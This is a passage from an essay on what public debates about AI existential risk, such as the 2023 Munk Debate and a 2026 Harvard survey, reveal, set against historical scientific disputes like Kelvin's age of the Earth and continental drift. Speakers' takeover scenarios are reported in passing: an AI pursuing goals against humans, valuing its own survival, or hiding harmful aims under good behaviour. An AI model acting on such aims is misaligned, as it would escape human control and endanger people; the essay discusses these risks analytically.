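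The 57% shown as the final result of Steve Bannon's Toronto debate was a mistake. The organisers were using electronic voting instead of paper ballots for the first time, and the operator put up the wrong slide. HuffPost Canada (2018) reported that the 57% were the people who had said at the start that they were open to changing their minds. The real final vote was 28% for the motion and 72% against, almost the same as the opening vote, and the organisers declared a draw. They posted the correction within minutes, but news outlets had already picked up the wrong result. Global News' *Chanting protesters delay Toronto debate involving ex-Trump strategist Steve Bannon* (2018) now has an editor's note correcting its figures.

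More than half the audience had said they might change their minds, but the vote totals hardly moved. In the organisers' online poll, 88% of viewers said the debate had left their opinions unchanged, which suggests that the totals weren't hiding many switches in opposite directions.

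## Public debates on AI existential risk and their results

The best-known public debate on AI existential risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who studies machine learning and had called for a pause in AI development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies AI and cognitive science. LeCun and Mitchell won by a swing of three percentage points, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

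### What the four speakers argued

According to Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and then a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of discussion followed, and then closing statements.

Tegmark told The Hub (2023), in an interview recorded before the debate, that superhuman AI could wipe people out in three ways, and he made the same case on stage. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might get hold of an obedient AI. Or companies, armies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that refused would be outcompeted, until people were no longer in control or needed.

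LeCun answered that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He agreed that current chatbots may be uncontrollable, but expected developers to replace them with systems designed around fixed objectives and safety constraints. Developers would start with a system about as clever as a mouse and make it smarter only once it behaved well. He also argued that if criminals used AI to do harm, the "good guys" would be far more numerous and have better AI.

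Bengio argued that the brain is a machine, so there is no scientific reason to think people can't build an equally intelligent one. He thought this might happen within a few years or a few decades. If such a machine came to value its own survival, people could lose control of their future even if they didn't die out.

Mitchell called these fears speculation. Researchers had made similar predictions in the 1950s and 1960s and been wrong. She also rejected the idea that a machine could be smarter than people in every way yet misunderstand a request so badly that it killed them all. In her view, talk of extinction drew attention away from harms such as disinformation.

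Goldman's test would have been hard to apply here. One of von Wendt's readers thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the obvious reply to Mitchell, that a superintelligent AI might understand what people wanted and not care. But Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, includes their side's argument that it is naive to expect a smarter AI to care about people. Ruth would have to decide whether a general remark, made at another point in the discussion, counts as a reply to Mitchell.

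### Different reasons for the same vote

Von Wendt also recorded where each speaker stood:

| Speaker | Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | How likely is an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | More than 10% |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | No figure recorded |
| LeCun | Yes, though important elements are missing | About as likely as an asteroid wiping people out |
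| Mitchell | No | Negligible |

He had originally listed Bengio's estimate of the risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If someone who knew the subject and was writing about the debate could confuse the two, many people in the hall may have too.

Bengio and Tegmark held almost the same view, but LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about whether superhuman AI was a realistic prospect. One speaker compared the dispute to a boat that might be heading for a waterfall. In those terms, Bengio worried about the waterfall, Mitchell doubted that there was one, and LeCun thought the crew could work out how to deal with it as they got closer. Spectators could vote against the motion for either LeCun's reason or Mitchell's, so their side could win votes from people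 who rejected the other reason.

The motion also left it unclear whether a danger counts as a threat if people are going to avert it. LeCun thought engineers would prevent a catastrophe, so he saw no existential threat. Bengio replied that anyone who proposes a solution admits there is a problem. They disagreed partly about how likely the engineers were to succeed and partly about what "threat" means.

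The motion also did not specify a date or a minimum probability. Mitchell argued about the foreseeable future, while her opponents worried about superhuman AI whenever it might come. Tegmark said in his closing statement that even a small chance of catastrophe made AI an existential threat. By that standard, a spectator who put the risk at 2% should have voted for the motion, but another with the same estimate could have voted against it because they required a substantial risk in the near future.

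The speakers also argued about regulation and about whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms such as disinformation. Either subject could have changed a spectator's vote, although neither affects whether the threat exists.

### A second vote by email

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. When the organisers asked whether people might change their minds, 92% said yes, which the moderator thought could be a record for the series.

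The voting system failed at the end of the debate. The moderator asked for a show of hands, promised to email a ballot to all ticket buyers, and called the debate a draw for now. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage and found almost a tie.

The first published result was 61% support for the motion, which the organisers later changed to 64%. If the 61% came from the first half of the replies, 67% of the second half must have supported the motion, the same share as before the debate. Some accounts, including Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, report a swing of four points instead of three. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from a rounded 67% to a rounded 64% could be anything from two points to four.

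Von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many people replied, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on that number. Suppose nobody changed their mind and the people who replied were a random sample of the audience. With 100 replies, chance alone would move the result by at least three points in either direction about 59% of the time. With 300 replies, this would happen about 30% of the time, and with 1,000, about 5%.

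A large number of replies wouldn't prevent bias if one side was more likely to reply. Suppose 2,000 people voted in the hall, 67% of them for the motion, and none changed their minds. If 35% of supporters and 40% of opponents returned the email ballot, there would be 469 ballots for the motion and 264 against, and support would appear to fall to 64%.

Even if the swing was real, it doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive. If each side had converted one in ten of the other's supporters, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, finishing at 63.6%. The whole result could therefore be due to the usual disadvantage of starting ahead, which is having more supporters to lose.

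The Toronto result would narrowly count as a win under the five-point rule that Epstein applies at the Soho Forum, because one side lost three points and the other gained three, a margin of six. But the Forum counts only people who vote twice, and that safeguard is hard to match when half the voting happens by email.

Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote totals can't establish this because they give only the net change. If the same 1,000 people had voted both times, 30 might have stopped supporting the motion while nobody started, or 360 might have stopped while 330 started. The share who switched could be anywhere from 3% to 69%.

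LeCun and Mitchell's win should therefore barely change Ruth's view of AI. She might still learn something from what the speakers said, but people who watched closely disagreed about that too.

### Viewers who disagreed about who argued better

Von Wendt does outreach on AI safety and calls himself "heavily biased". He expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, and after watching he still thought their arguments far stronger. But he admitted that LeCun and Mitchell came across as quite convincing. He suspects that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the risk made LeCun look moderate. Her points, such as the claim that people have always feared new technology, were also familiar to almost everyone, while the case for worrying was harder to follow without some background.

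Tim Scarfe and David Foster reached the opposite verdict in a discussion summarised in Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*. They strongly agreed with Mitchell and thought Bengio relied more on speculation about future technology than on evidence from existing systems.

One of von Wendt's readers also thought that LeCun and Mitchell had the best points and that Tegmark attacked positions nobody held. Yet this reader moved towards Bengio and came away more worried, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had offered only arguments the reader already knew and accepted. That is reasonable, since a new argument may deserve some weight even if it comes from the side that argued worse, and people shouldn't be moved again by a familiar argument just because a speaker presents it well.

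### An audience that moved towards worry

At Harvard on 11 March 2026, an audience moved the other way. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

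Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. This makes the change look larger than it was, because a median can jump by a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

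How people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

These groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. They may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, while people who knew the subject had already taken those arguments into account. If so, the newcomers' response could be sensible. But they may also have been less able to spot weaknesses in the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better appreciate some objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human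 goals.

The expert group is too small to show which of these explanations is right. If experts were as likely to move up as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The experts also rated their own expertise, and only two of them changed their answers.

The event was closer to a consultancy than to a debate because, although Kestin raised objections, nobody on stage was there to defend a low estimate. In the experiments on COVID-19 claims and little-known science, hearing one adviser made judges more confident without making them more accurate. At Harvard, average confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people with little prior familiarity. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and he and Kestin acknowledge that attendees chose to come to an event with a provocative title and may have felt pressure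 to report higher estimates.

They report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This is strong evidence that the event tended to raise people's estimates rather than move them up and down equally often. It is not evidence about whether the higher estimates are closer to the truth, so Ruth would be badly mistaken to multiply her odds of extinction by this ratio.

The survey measured how much people's risk estimates changed, which the Toronto vote could not. Someone whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% would probably have supported the Munk motion both before and after the debate, so an Oxford-style vote would have missed the change. It would have recorded a smaller change, from 6% to 4%, if the spectator thought 5% was the smallest risk worth calling a threat.

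### Other motions, other audiences

Two weeks before the Munk Debate, a London debating club agreed that AI "will benefit humanity", according to The Sylvans' *Artificial intelligence debate* (2023). A person could consistently hold both this view and the majority view in Toronto. For example, they might expect AI to cure diseases and still think it has a 5% chance of destroying humanity.

A speaker in a student debate at University College London asked who thought AI was an existential risk. The organiser recalls in *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate* that about two thirds of the students raised their hands. This is close to the first vote in Toronto, but the figure is from memory, and students who weren't sure may have copied their neighbours. Perhaps fewer than a quarter of the students had read much about AI safety.

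Some motions combine a claim about risk with a policy proposal. Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* presents a Soho Forum debate between the philosopher Susan Schneider and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe on whether AI threatens humanity's survival in a way that government must actively address. A spectator who greatly fears AI but distrusts government even more would have to vote against the motion. That position may be common among the forum's libertarian following, so a defeat for Schneider would show little about how dangerous the audience thought AI was.

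An older debate, on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence", was so broad that it hardly concerned extinction. Beforehand, 30% of the audience agreed with the motion, 41% disagreed and 29% were undecided, but the side that distrusted AI won in the hall. Vice's reporter changed sides during the evening, according to *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*. The woman in the next seat was asleep by the end, having voted "undecided" because she didn't know much about the subject.

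Students at the University of Virginia debated the narrower claim that AI will significantly increase biological risk within five years. The pair who argued for the claim won $4,000 for the most convincing case, according to the university's *The Jefferson Society crowns winners of the first Martin Skeptical Debate*. The five-year deadline makes the claim easier to check, although people may still disagree about what counts as a significant increase.

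### Debates without a verdict

Speakers in a podcast debate have time to change the question. On 21 November 2025, Tegmark debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on Doom Debates. The podcast's host, Liron Shapira, thinks AI will probably cause human extinction. Tegmark argued for banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and until the public strongly supports it.

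According to Shapira's published transcript of *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics. Tegmark replied that the law wouldn't need a definition, because companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was safe, as drug companies already do with medicines. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing system instead of a ban, and warned that established businesses would use it to block useful technology.

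Ball preferred to rely largely on existing law, under which people can sue a company whose product harms them. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that lawsuits would not help in that case, and that very large, unlikely harms are a classic reason for other kinds of policy. Ruth can rely on that concession, but it concerns what the law can do after a catastrophe, not how likely one is. Ball thought the risks were possible but less likely than Tegmark did, and said there was still no persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen.

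The programme held no audience vote and went from closing statements to the host's recap. If listeners had voted on a ban, it would have been hard to tell whether those who sided with Tegmark wanted the ban or the licensing system.

At a conference in Berkeley on 6 June 2026, Shapira defended three claims, starting with "Godlike ASI is coming soon" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), against one challenger after another. Spectators held flags, and when about half the flags were up, the next challenger took over. A raised flag meant that a spectator wanted to move on, which could be because the challenger was losing, the exchange had become dull or the spectator disliked Shapira's reply.

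In the transcript, Shapira (2026) and the first challenger, Igor, disagree about whether AI will run short of electrical power. Igor then says he doesn't expect godlike AI before 2032. Shapira answers that 2032 is what he means by "soon", and little of their disagreement is left. Later, a challenger called Ishan argues that an untrained AI has no goals, so there is no reason to expect a hidden wish to kill people underneath its good behaviour. Shapira starts to explain what kind of evidence he thinks is possible, but the audience raises its flags and the producer calls the next challenger. Anyone counting unanswered points would have to allow for this interruption.

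### What the results depend on

These debates and surveys can't show how much of a result comes from the arguments. Tegmark spoke in both Toronto and the Doom Debates episode, but the motion, opponent and format were different. The Toronto audience moved slightly away from worry and the Harvard audience moved towards it, but the Harvard event had a different speaker, no opposing expert and a different way of measuring opinion. It was also held almost three years later, after AI had become much more capable.

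A debate vote partly reflects what people had seen by then, and the evidence keeps changing. When Mitchell dismissed the threat as speculation in Toronto in 2023, the audience had known about ChatGPT for only seven months. After the break-ins of 2026, the same argument would probably meet different objections, even if LeCun is right that those incidents reflected badly designed tests.

Organisers could separate some of these influences by randomly assigning spectators to vote on differently worded motions after the same debate. If support fell under one wording and rose under another, the speakers' arguments couldn't fully explain the results. Repeating the debate with new speakers on each side would help to show how much the result depended on Tegmark or LeCun. Even then, the organisers would learn only what persuades audiences, because nobody can yet check whether any vote on AI existential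 risk was right.

Some of the speakers' predictions are easier to check. Before the Toronto debate, LeCun told The Hub that the language models behind ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if developers could scale them to human-level intelligence. He didn't believe scaling alone could achieve that, and bet that more controllable systems would replace these models within five years, by June 2028. If he loses the bet and models of the same kind reach human level, his main reason for confidence in 2023 will not apply to the AI that companies have built.

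## Scientific disputes whose apparent winners were wrong

Nobody can yet check who is right about AI existential risk, but scientists have settled many older disputes, and in some famous ones the side that seemed to have won was wrong. The losers had argued poorly, had less prestige, or needed evidence that nobody had collected yet. A novice like Ruth could make up for a speaker's poor arguing by reading their papers, and for an opponent's fame by asking other experts, but she couldn't make up for missing evidence.

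### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In the early 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the Earth's age from the rate at which temperature rises with depth. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter explain his method in American Scientist (2007). Kelvin assumed that the Earth had begun as a uniformly hot ball, at about 3,900°C, and had cooled from the surface inward. In such a ball, the temperature just below the surface at first rises steeply with depth. The rise becomes gentler as the cold outer layer thickens, so its steepness shows how long the ball has been cooling. Measurements in the Earth's crust averaged about 36°C per kilometre, and Kelvin concluded that the planet was between 24 million and 400 million years old.

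Kelvin also calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years, and he later cut his estimate for the age of the Earth to about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

In 1867 Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay how much time geological history needed. Ramsay couldn't suggest a limit and agreed that it might have lasted 10 billion years. Kelvin then asked how the Sun, a finite body, could have shone for a trillion years. Ramsay replied that he could no more understand the physicists' reasons than Kelvin could understand the geologists'.

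Kelvin easily won this exchange, at least as he told it. But 10 billion years is only about twice the true figure, while 100 million is 45 times too low. The correct answer to his question about the Sun was nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about in 1867.

*John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (England et al.) notes that geologists went on opposing Kelvin's figure almost unanimously. But Kelvin persuaded them, correctly, that the Earth had a finite age and that they should try to calculate it. Many of their own estimates were just as wrong as his.

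Kelvin's former assistant John Perry found the mistake in Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age. If the deep interior flows, even very slowly, it carries heat upwards and keeps the rock near the surface warm for much longer. With a solid outer layer 50 kilometres thick, the measured temperatures fitted any age up to two or three billion years. Perry first tried to convince Kelvin in private, then published the argument in *Nature* in 1895.

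Kelvin missed the point. Biologists welcomed Perry's conclusion but admitted they couldn't follow his reasoning. Perry revered Kelvin and soon turned to other work, so his rebuttal had little effect, although it was sound and had appeared in a leading journal. A novice who had read both men would have known that their calculations disagreed, but not which one to believe.

### Continental drift without an adequate force

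The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America seemed to fit together, and distant continents had similar fossils and rocks. Traces of an ancient ice age were scattered across half the globe, some in hot deserts, but on Wegener's map of the old landmass they clustered around the South Pole.

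Krill (2011) writes in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* that Alfred Wegener never visited North America, which would rule out the story that American geologists humiliated him in person at a symposium in New York in 1926. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* tells that story, describing him smoking his pipe while speakers insulted his theory of continental drift. The symposium lasted one evening, and Krill found no record of exactly who attended or what they said.

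Historians instead have a 1928 book, *Theory of Continental Drift*, which includes papers by Europeans who probably did not attend the New York meeting. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the meeting mattered little compared with the book, and that the geologists Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert dealt the theory its final blow in 1932.

The critics' best-known objection in the book was that no known force could push continents through the solid rock beneath them. Wegener had suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and from tides, which were far too weak. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, who convened the symposium and favoured drift, admitted the difficulty. Wegener wrote in 1929 that a complete solution would probably be a long time coming. The critics had an objection that their opponents could not answer, and they were right about Wegener's forces, but they were wrong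 to conclude that continents don't move.

Van der Gracht explained why the conclusion didn't follow. Geologists had once insisted that huge sheets of rock could not have slid over one another in the Alps. Evidence later proved that they had, although how they had slid remained almost as much of a mystery as before. A missing explanation is some reason to doubt that something happened, but good enough evidence can outweigh that doubt.

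In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes denies that Americans rejected the theory because it lacked a force to move the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes soon proposed that slow currents of rock carry the continents, which is close to the modern explanation. Many geologists thought he had found the cause, but American opposition continued. Oreskes attributes this opposition partly to American ideas about scientific method, which required researchers to weigh several hypotheses instead of collecting evidence for one. Drift also conflicted with a theory of what holds mountains up, which had made accurate predictions across the United States.

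The critics' own case had a large gap, which someone who counted only what Wegener couldn't explain would have missed. To explain the matching fossils, Schuchert and Willis proposed that narrow strips of land had once joined the continents and then sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for these strips, yet the idea won wide acceptance.

Some of the arguments could also be checked without knowing geology. Schuchert quoted another critic's claim that, if the continents were pushed together, mountains in Argentina would lie 1,200 miles from their continuation in South Africa. According to Krill, who openly takes Wegener's side, Schuchert had tested the fit on his own globe and found a gap of at most 350 miles. Anyone with a globe and tracing paper could have found that the 1,200-mile figure was doubtful.

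New evidence settled the dispute over continental drift. In the 1950s, magnetism in old rocks suggested that continents had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. By 1966 researchers had confirmed that magnetic stripes on the ocean floor recorded its gradual spreading. Eos describes a later symposium on the history of the Earth's crust that helped persuade the remaining American doubters. The side that prevailed there was right, and it had much better evidence than Wegener had.

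Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained in detail how AI would kill everyone resembles the objection about Wegener's forces. People worried about AI may be right even if they can't fully answer it. But plenty of false theories have lacked a mechanism too, so Ruth can't treat the missing explanation as evidence in their favour.

### Eddington and Chandrasekhar

Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar was 24 when he spoke to the Royal Astronomical Society in London in January 1935. He had calculated that a white dwarf, the dense remnant that many stars leave when they run out of fuel, has a maximum mass, now put at about 1.44 times that of the Sun. Arthur Eddington, one of the most famous astronomers in the world, had arranged to speak immediately after him.

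Eddington said that Chandrasekhar's formula improperly combined relativity with non-relativistic quantum theory. He also thought there should be a law of nature to stop a star "from behaving in this absurd way". According to *Chandrasekhar and the history of astronomy*, this exchange is unusually well documented because the magazine *The Observatory* printed near-verbatim accounts of the society's meetings.

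Chandrasekhar wasn't sure what happened to a star too heavy to become a white dwarf. He suggested that it would shed mass until it was light enough. He did have an answer to Eddington's attack on his formula, but he wasn't allowed to give it when Eddington ridiculed his work for an hour at a conference in Paris that July. Chandrasekhar sent the chairman a note asking to reply, and the chairman wrote back that he would prefer him not to. An audience counting unanswered points would have counted Eddington's attack against Chandrasekhar.

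MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute* also quotes William McCrea, who heard the London exchange. McCrea recalled in 1979 that Eddington's arguments had seemed superficially satisfying and that, "since they satisfied Eddington", he had let the matter go. If many of his colleagues reasoned the same way, their agreement added little evidence beyond Eddington's own opinion. Goldman makes a similar point about a guru's followers.

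Chandrasekhar asked the physicists in Niels Bohr's group in Copenhagen for help, and they told him they could see no meaning in Eddington's statements. Wolfgang Pauli also agreed with Chandrasekhar, but none of them would say so publicly at the time, saying they were too busy. *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (2017) adds that physicists were wary of Eddington's influence and no longer took him seriously enough to want an argument with him. Astronomers still regarded him as an authority.

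A novice would therefore have got a worse answer by asking astronomers who was right than by asking physicists. The disputed step was in physics, and Eddington's reputation had come mostly from astronomy. In the earlier model, prestige like his has the same effect as greater debating skill, since it helps a speaker win whether or not they are right. His apparent victory was weak evidence for his view, much weaker than a victory for Chandrasekhar would have been for the limit.

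Later in 1935, Chandrasekhar and the physicist Christian Møller published a reply in which they derived the disputed formula using Eddington's own methods. Other physicists published rebuttals in 1936 and 1942. Later work showed that the heaviest stars end as neutron stars or black holes, and Chandrasekhar won a Nobel Prize in 1983.

Eddington argued that every star ends as a white dwarf. *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022) puts the share at about 97%, because most heavy stars lose enough mass to become one. Eddington would have been right if the motion had been that "nearly all stars become white dwarfs", although his arguments against Chandrasekhar's limit were wrong.

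### Shapley and Curtis in Washington

On 26 April 1920 Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis spoke to the National Academy of Sciences in Washington about the size of the universe. Curtis argued that spiral nebulae were separate galaxies far beyond the Milky Way. Shapley thought the Milky Way was far larger than Curtis did, and that the nebulae were not comparable galaxies. He also placed the Sun far from the Milky Way's centre, while Curtis placed it much closer.

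For decades historians treated two technical papers from 1921 as the text of the debate between Shapley and Curtis. Hoskin (1976), in *The 'Great Debate'*, used the speakers' letters and scripts to show that the evening had been very different. Shapley hoped to become director of the Harvard College Observatory, and someone from Harvard was coming to hear him. Curtis was an accomplished speaker, so Shapley got the organisers to drop the word "debate" and shorten the talks. He also arranged for his former teacher, Henry Norris Russell, to support him from the floor.

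Shapley gave a talk so elementary that he took more than six pages of his 19-page script to reach the definition of a light year. He spent the last three pages on a device for photographing faint stars. Curtis showed slides full of technical argument. Hoskin concludes that, if there was a contest, Curtis won it. The evidence is Curtis's letter telling his family that people had assured him he "came out considerably in front", and Russell's remark that Shapley needed to cultivate "the gift of the gab".

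Edwin Hubble settled the question of the nebulae a few years later. In the Andromeda nebula he found Cepheids, pulsating stars whose distance can be worked out from their brightness, and they were much too far away to belong to the Milky Way. When Hubble wrote to him, Shapley said, "Here is the letter that destroyed my universe," according to Science News' *A century ago, astronomy's Great Debate foreshadowed today's view of the universe*.

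Curtis, the better speaker, had therefore been right about the nebulae, but he was wrong about the Sun's distance from the centre of the galaxy. In *The 1920 Shapley-Curtis Discussion*, Trimble (1995) judges Curtis closer to the truth on seven of the 14 points on which the two men's papers disagreed and Shapley on three, with no clear winner on the other four. Curtis put the Sun about 10,000 light years from the centre, and Shapley put it about 65,000 away. In 1985 astronomers adopted a figure of about 28,000, so choosing either man's figure would have meant being wrong by a factor of more than two.

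Curtis also couldn't properly answer one objection. Adriaan van Maanen, a colleague of Shapley's, had reported measuring the rotation of spiral nebulae over a few years. If the nebulae were as distant as Curtis claimed, they would have been spinning impossibly fast. Curtis agreed that such measurements, if correct, would be fatal to his theory, and said only that nobody should trust such tiny movements in such fuzzy objects. Another astronomer later remeasured the same photographic plates and found no rotation, though nobody has ever been sure what van Maanen did wrong.

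Ruth might have marked Curtis down for dismissing inconvenient data without finding a fault in it. He was right, but people defending false theories also say the data must be wrong. She would have needed to know how reliable such measurements usually were, and only specialists could have told her that.

Later writers disagree even about who won. Trimble notes that casual modern accounts tend to favour Shapley, and *Scaling Laws in the Distribution of Galaxies* says that he "won the day for all the wrong reasons". A historian who relied on that review would list the debate as a victory for the mistaken side, but Hoskin's account would lead them to list it as a victory for the side that was right about the nebulae.

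### A victory that grew afterwards

The most famous victory in a scientific argument is probably Thomas Henry Huxley's over Samuel Wilberforce, the Bishop of Oxford, on 30 June 1860. In the usual story, Wilberforce asked whether Huxley was descended from an ape on his grandfather's or grandmother's side. Huxley answered that he would rather be descended from an ape than from a bishop who twisted the facts, and so won a hostile audience over to evolution.

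Smith explains in *The Huxley-Wilberforce 'Debate' on Evolution, 30 June 1860* that there was no formal debate. Huxley and Wilberforce spoke during the discussion of someone else's paper, and *The Athenaeum* reported speeches by nine people that day, according to Gauld in *The Huxley-Wilberforce Debate*. The magazine's long report mentioned neither Wilberforce's joke nor Huxley's retort. Wilberforce argued mainly on scientific grounds, for example that crosses between species produce sterile offspring. When Darwin read Wilberforce's written version, he called it "uncommonly clever".

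Witnesses disagreed about who won. Wilberforce wrote three days later that he had "thoroughly beat" Huxley. Joseph Hooker, a botanist on Huxley's side, thought that Huxley had answered admirably but hadn't carried the audience, and that his own speech, the last of the day, had damaged Wilberforce more. The legend of Huxley's victory developed in the 1880s and 1890s, when Darwin's son and Huxley's son wrote their fathers' biographies, relying mostly on the memories of their fathers' allies. By then many more people accepted evolution.

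Huxley's supposed victory over Wilberforce is weak evidence that debate favours the truth, because his son's account of it may have become the standard one because Huxley was right about evolution. If evolution had turned out to be false, the standard account might have come from Wilberforce's son, who also wrote a biography of his father.

### Why a list of upsets gives no rate

These cases show that a side can leave serious objections unanswered, or lose its audience, and still be right. They don't show how often this happens, because writers choose surprising examples. Suppose the better-received side is right in 900 of 1,000 disputes. If historians retell one in ten of the 100 upsets and one in a hundred of the 900 ordinary results, readers will hear about ten upsets and nine ordinary results. They might conclude that a side's reception is no guide to whether it is right, even though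 the better-received side was right nine times out of ten.

Retelling can also change who is remembered as the winner. Suppose that 100 debates produced 40 clear winners, half of them right, and 60 draws. If later admirers retell 20 of the draws as victories for the side that proved correct, the record will show 60 clear winners, 40 of them right, and the winners' apparent accuracy will rise from 50% to 67%. The Huxley legend would bias a count in this direction. The story of Wegener and his pipe would bias it the other way, because a meeting he didn't attend makes a better story when retold as the establishment insulting a lone genius.

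Memorable explanations can spread in the same way. Many scientists believe that the discovery of radioactivity exposed Kelvin's mistake, partly because the physicist Ernest Rutherford loved to tell the story of announcing this while Kelvin dozed in the audience. England and his co-authors show that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation barely changes the age it gives. Kelvin's error about the Earth was the one Perry had found.

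To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose disputes without looking at how they ended. They might take every exchange between opposing speakers in thirty years of *The Observatory*. For each exchange, they would list the exact questions in dispute, since a single verdict on the debate between Shapley and Curtis would hide the separate verdicts on its 14 questions. They would then use letters and diaries written before the answer was known to find out who seemed to win at the time. Alternatively, readers who didn't know the answer could judge transcripts with the speakers' names removed, which would also show how much of a victory like Eddington's came from his reputation.

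If the better-received side were right 62% of the time, as in the earlier model of an even match, such a study would need about 135 settled disputes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from a coin toss. Researchers would also have to report how many unsettled disputes they had excluded.

Those unsettled disputes may most resemble the argument over AI risk. Astronomers could resolve the dispute over the nebulae within a few years because Hubble had a powerful telescope and Andromeda contained the right kind of star. If being right helps a speaker mainly when decisive evidence is already obtainable, even a perfect sample of settled disputes would make debates look more reliable than they are on questions like Ruth's.

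## Experts who refuse to debate

Wolfgang Pauli and the physicists in Copenhagen thought Eddington was wrong about white dwarfs, but they would not say so publicly. An astronomer who noticed their silence might have concluded that Eddington had a point. An expert's refusal to debate is just as ambiguous. Opponents usually call it fear, while the expert says the debate would mislead people.

### Why biologists turned creationists down

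Creationists have challenged biologists to debate evolution for decades, and the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Dawkins held that scientists should decline. Their reason, according to an article in Skeptic magazine, was that appearing on stage with a creationist implies that there are two scientific views to choose between, when biologists settled the matter a century ago. The article's writer agreed, but debated the creationist Kent Hovind anyway, against the advice of a campus sceptics' group.

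On a radio programme in 2009, someone proposed that Dawkins debate Stephen Meyer, a defender of intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of a designer. Dawkins replied that he had already dealt with intelligent design, because it was creationism under another name. Stephen C. Meyer's website (2009) presented the exchange as Dawkins dodging Meyer.

Eugenie Scott's reasons were more practical. She ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, and had turned down many invitations to debate. In *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994), she explains that creationists usually organised the debates and brought in busloads of supporters. She compares the visiting scientist to the teams that lose to the Harlem Globetrotters, an exhibition basketball side, because nobody notices when those teams make good shots.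 She also feared that spectators would press their local science teacher to stop teaching evolution.

Scott wasn't worried that creationists would call scientists cowards, because she expected them to say so mainly to their own supporters or in a letter to a local newspaper that people would soon forget. That was reasonable in 1994, but social media has since made it much easier to tell millions of people that an expert is afraid.

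### A time budget for the Gish gallop

Scott's main objection was that correcting a false claim takes much longer than making one. In her example, a creationist says that even Gould denies that fossils support gradual evolution. The biologist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, that this is a separate question from whether it happens, and that no scientist's fame settles either question.

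Scott named a long run of such claims the "Gish gallop", after Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research. According to Scientific American (2024), Gish spoke fast and confidently, and left opponents a few minutes to sort half-truths from lies. In a 2023 definition that NCSE quotes, Scott says the information may be "accurate or not", as long as the opponent can't refute it in the time available.

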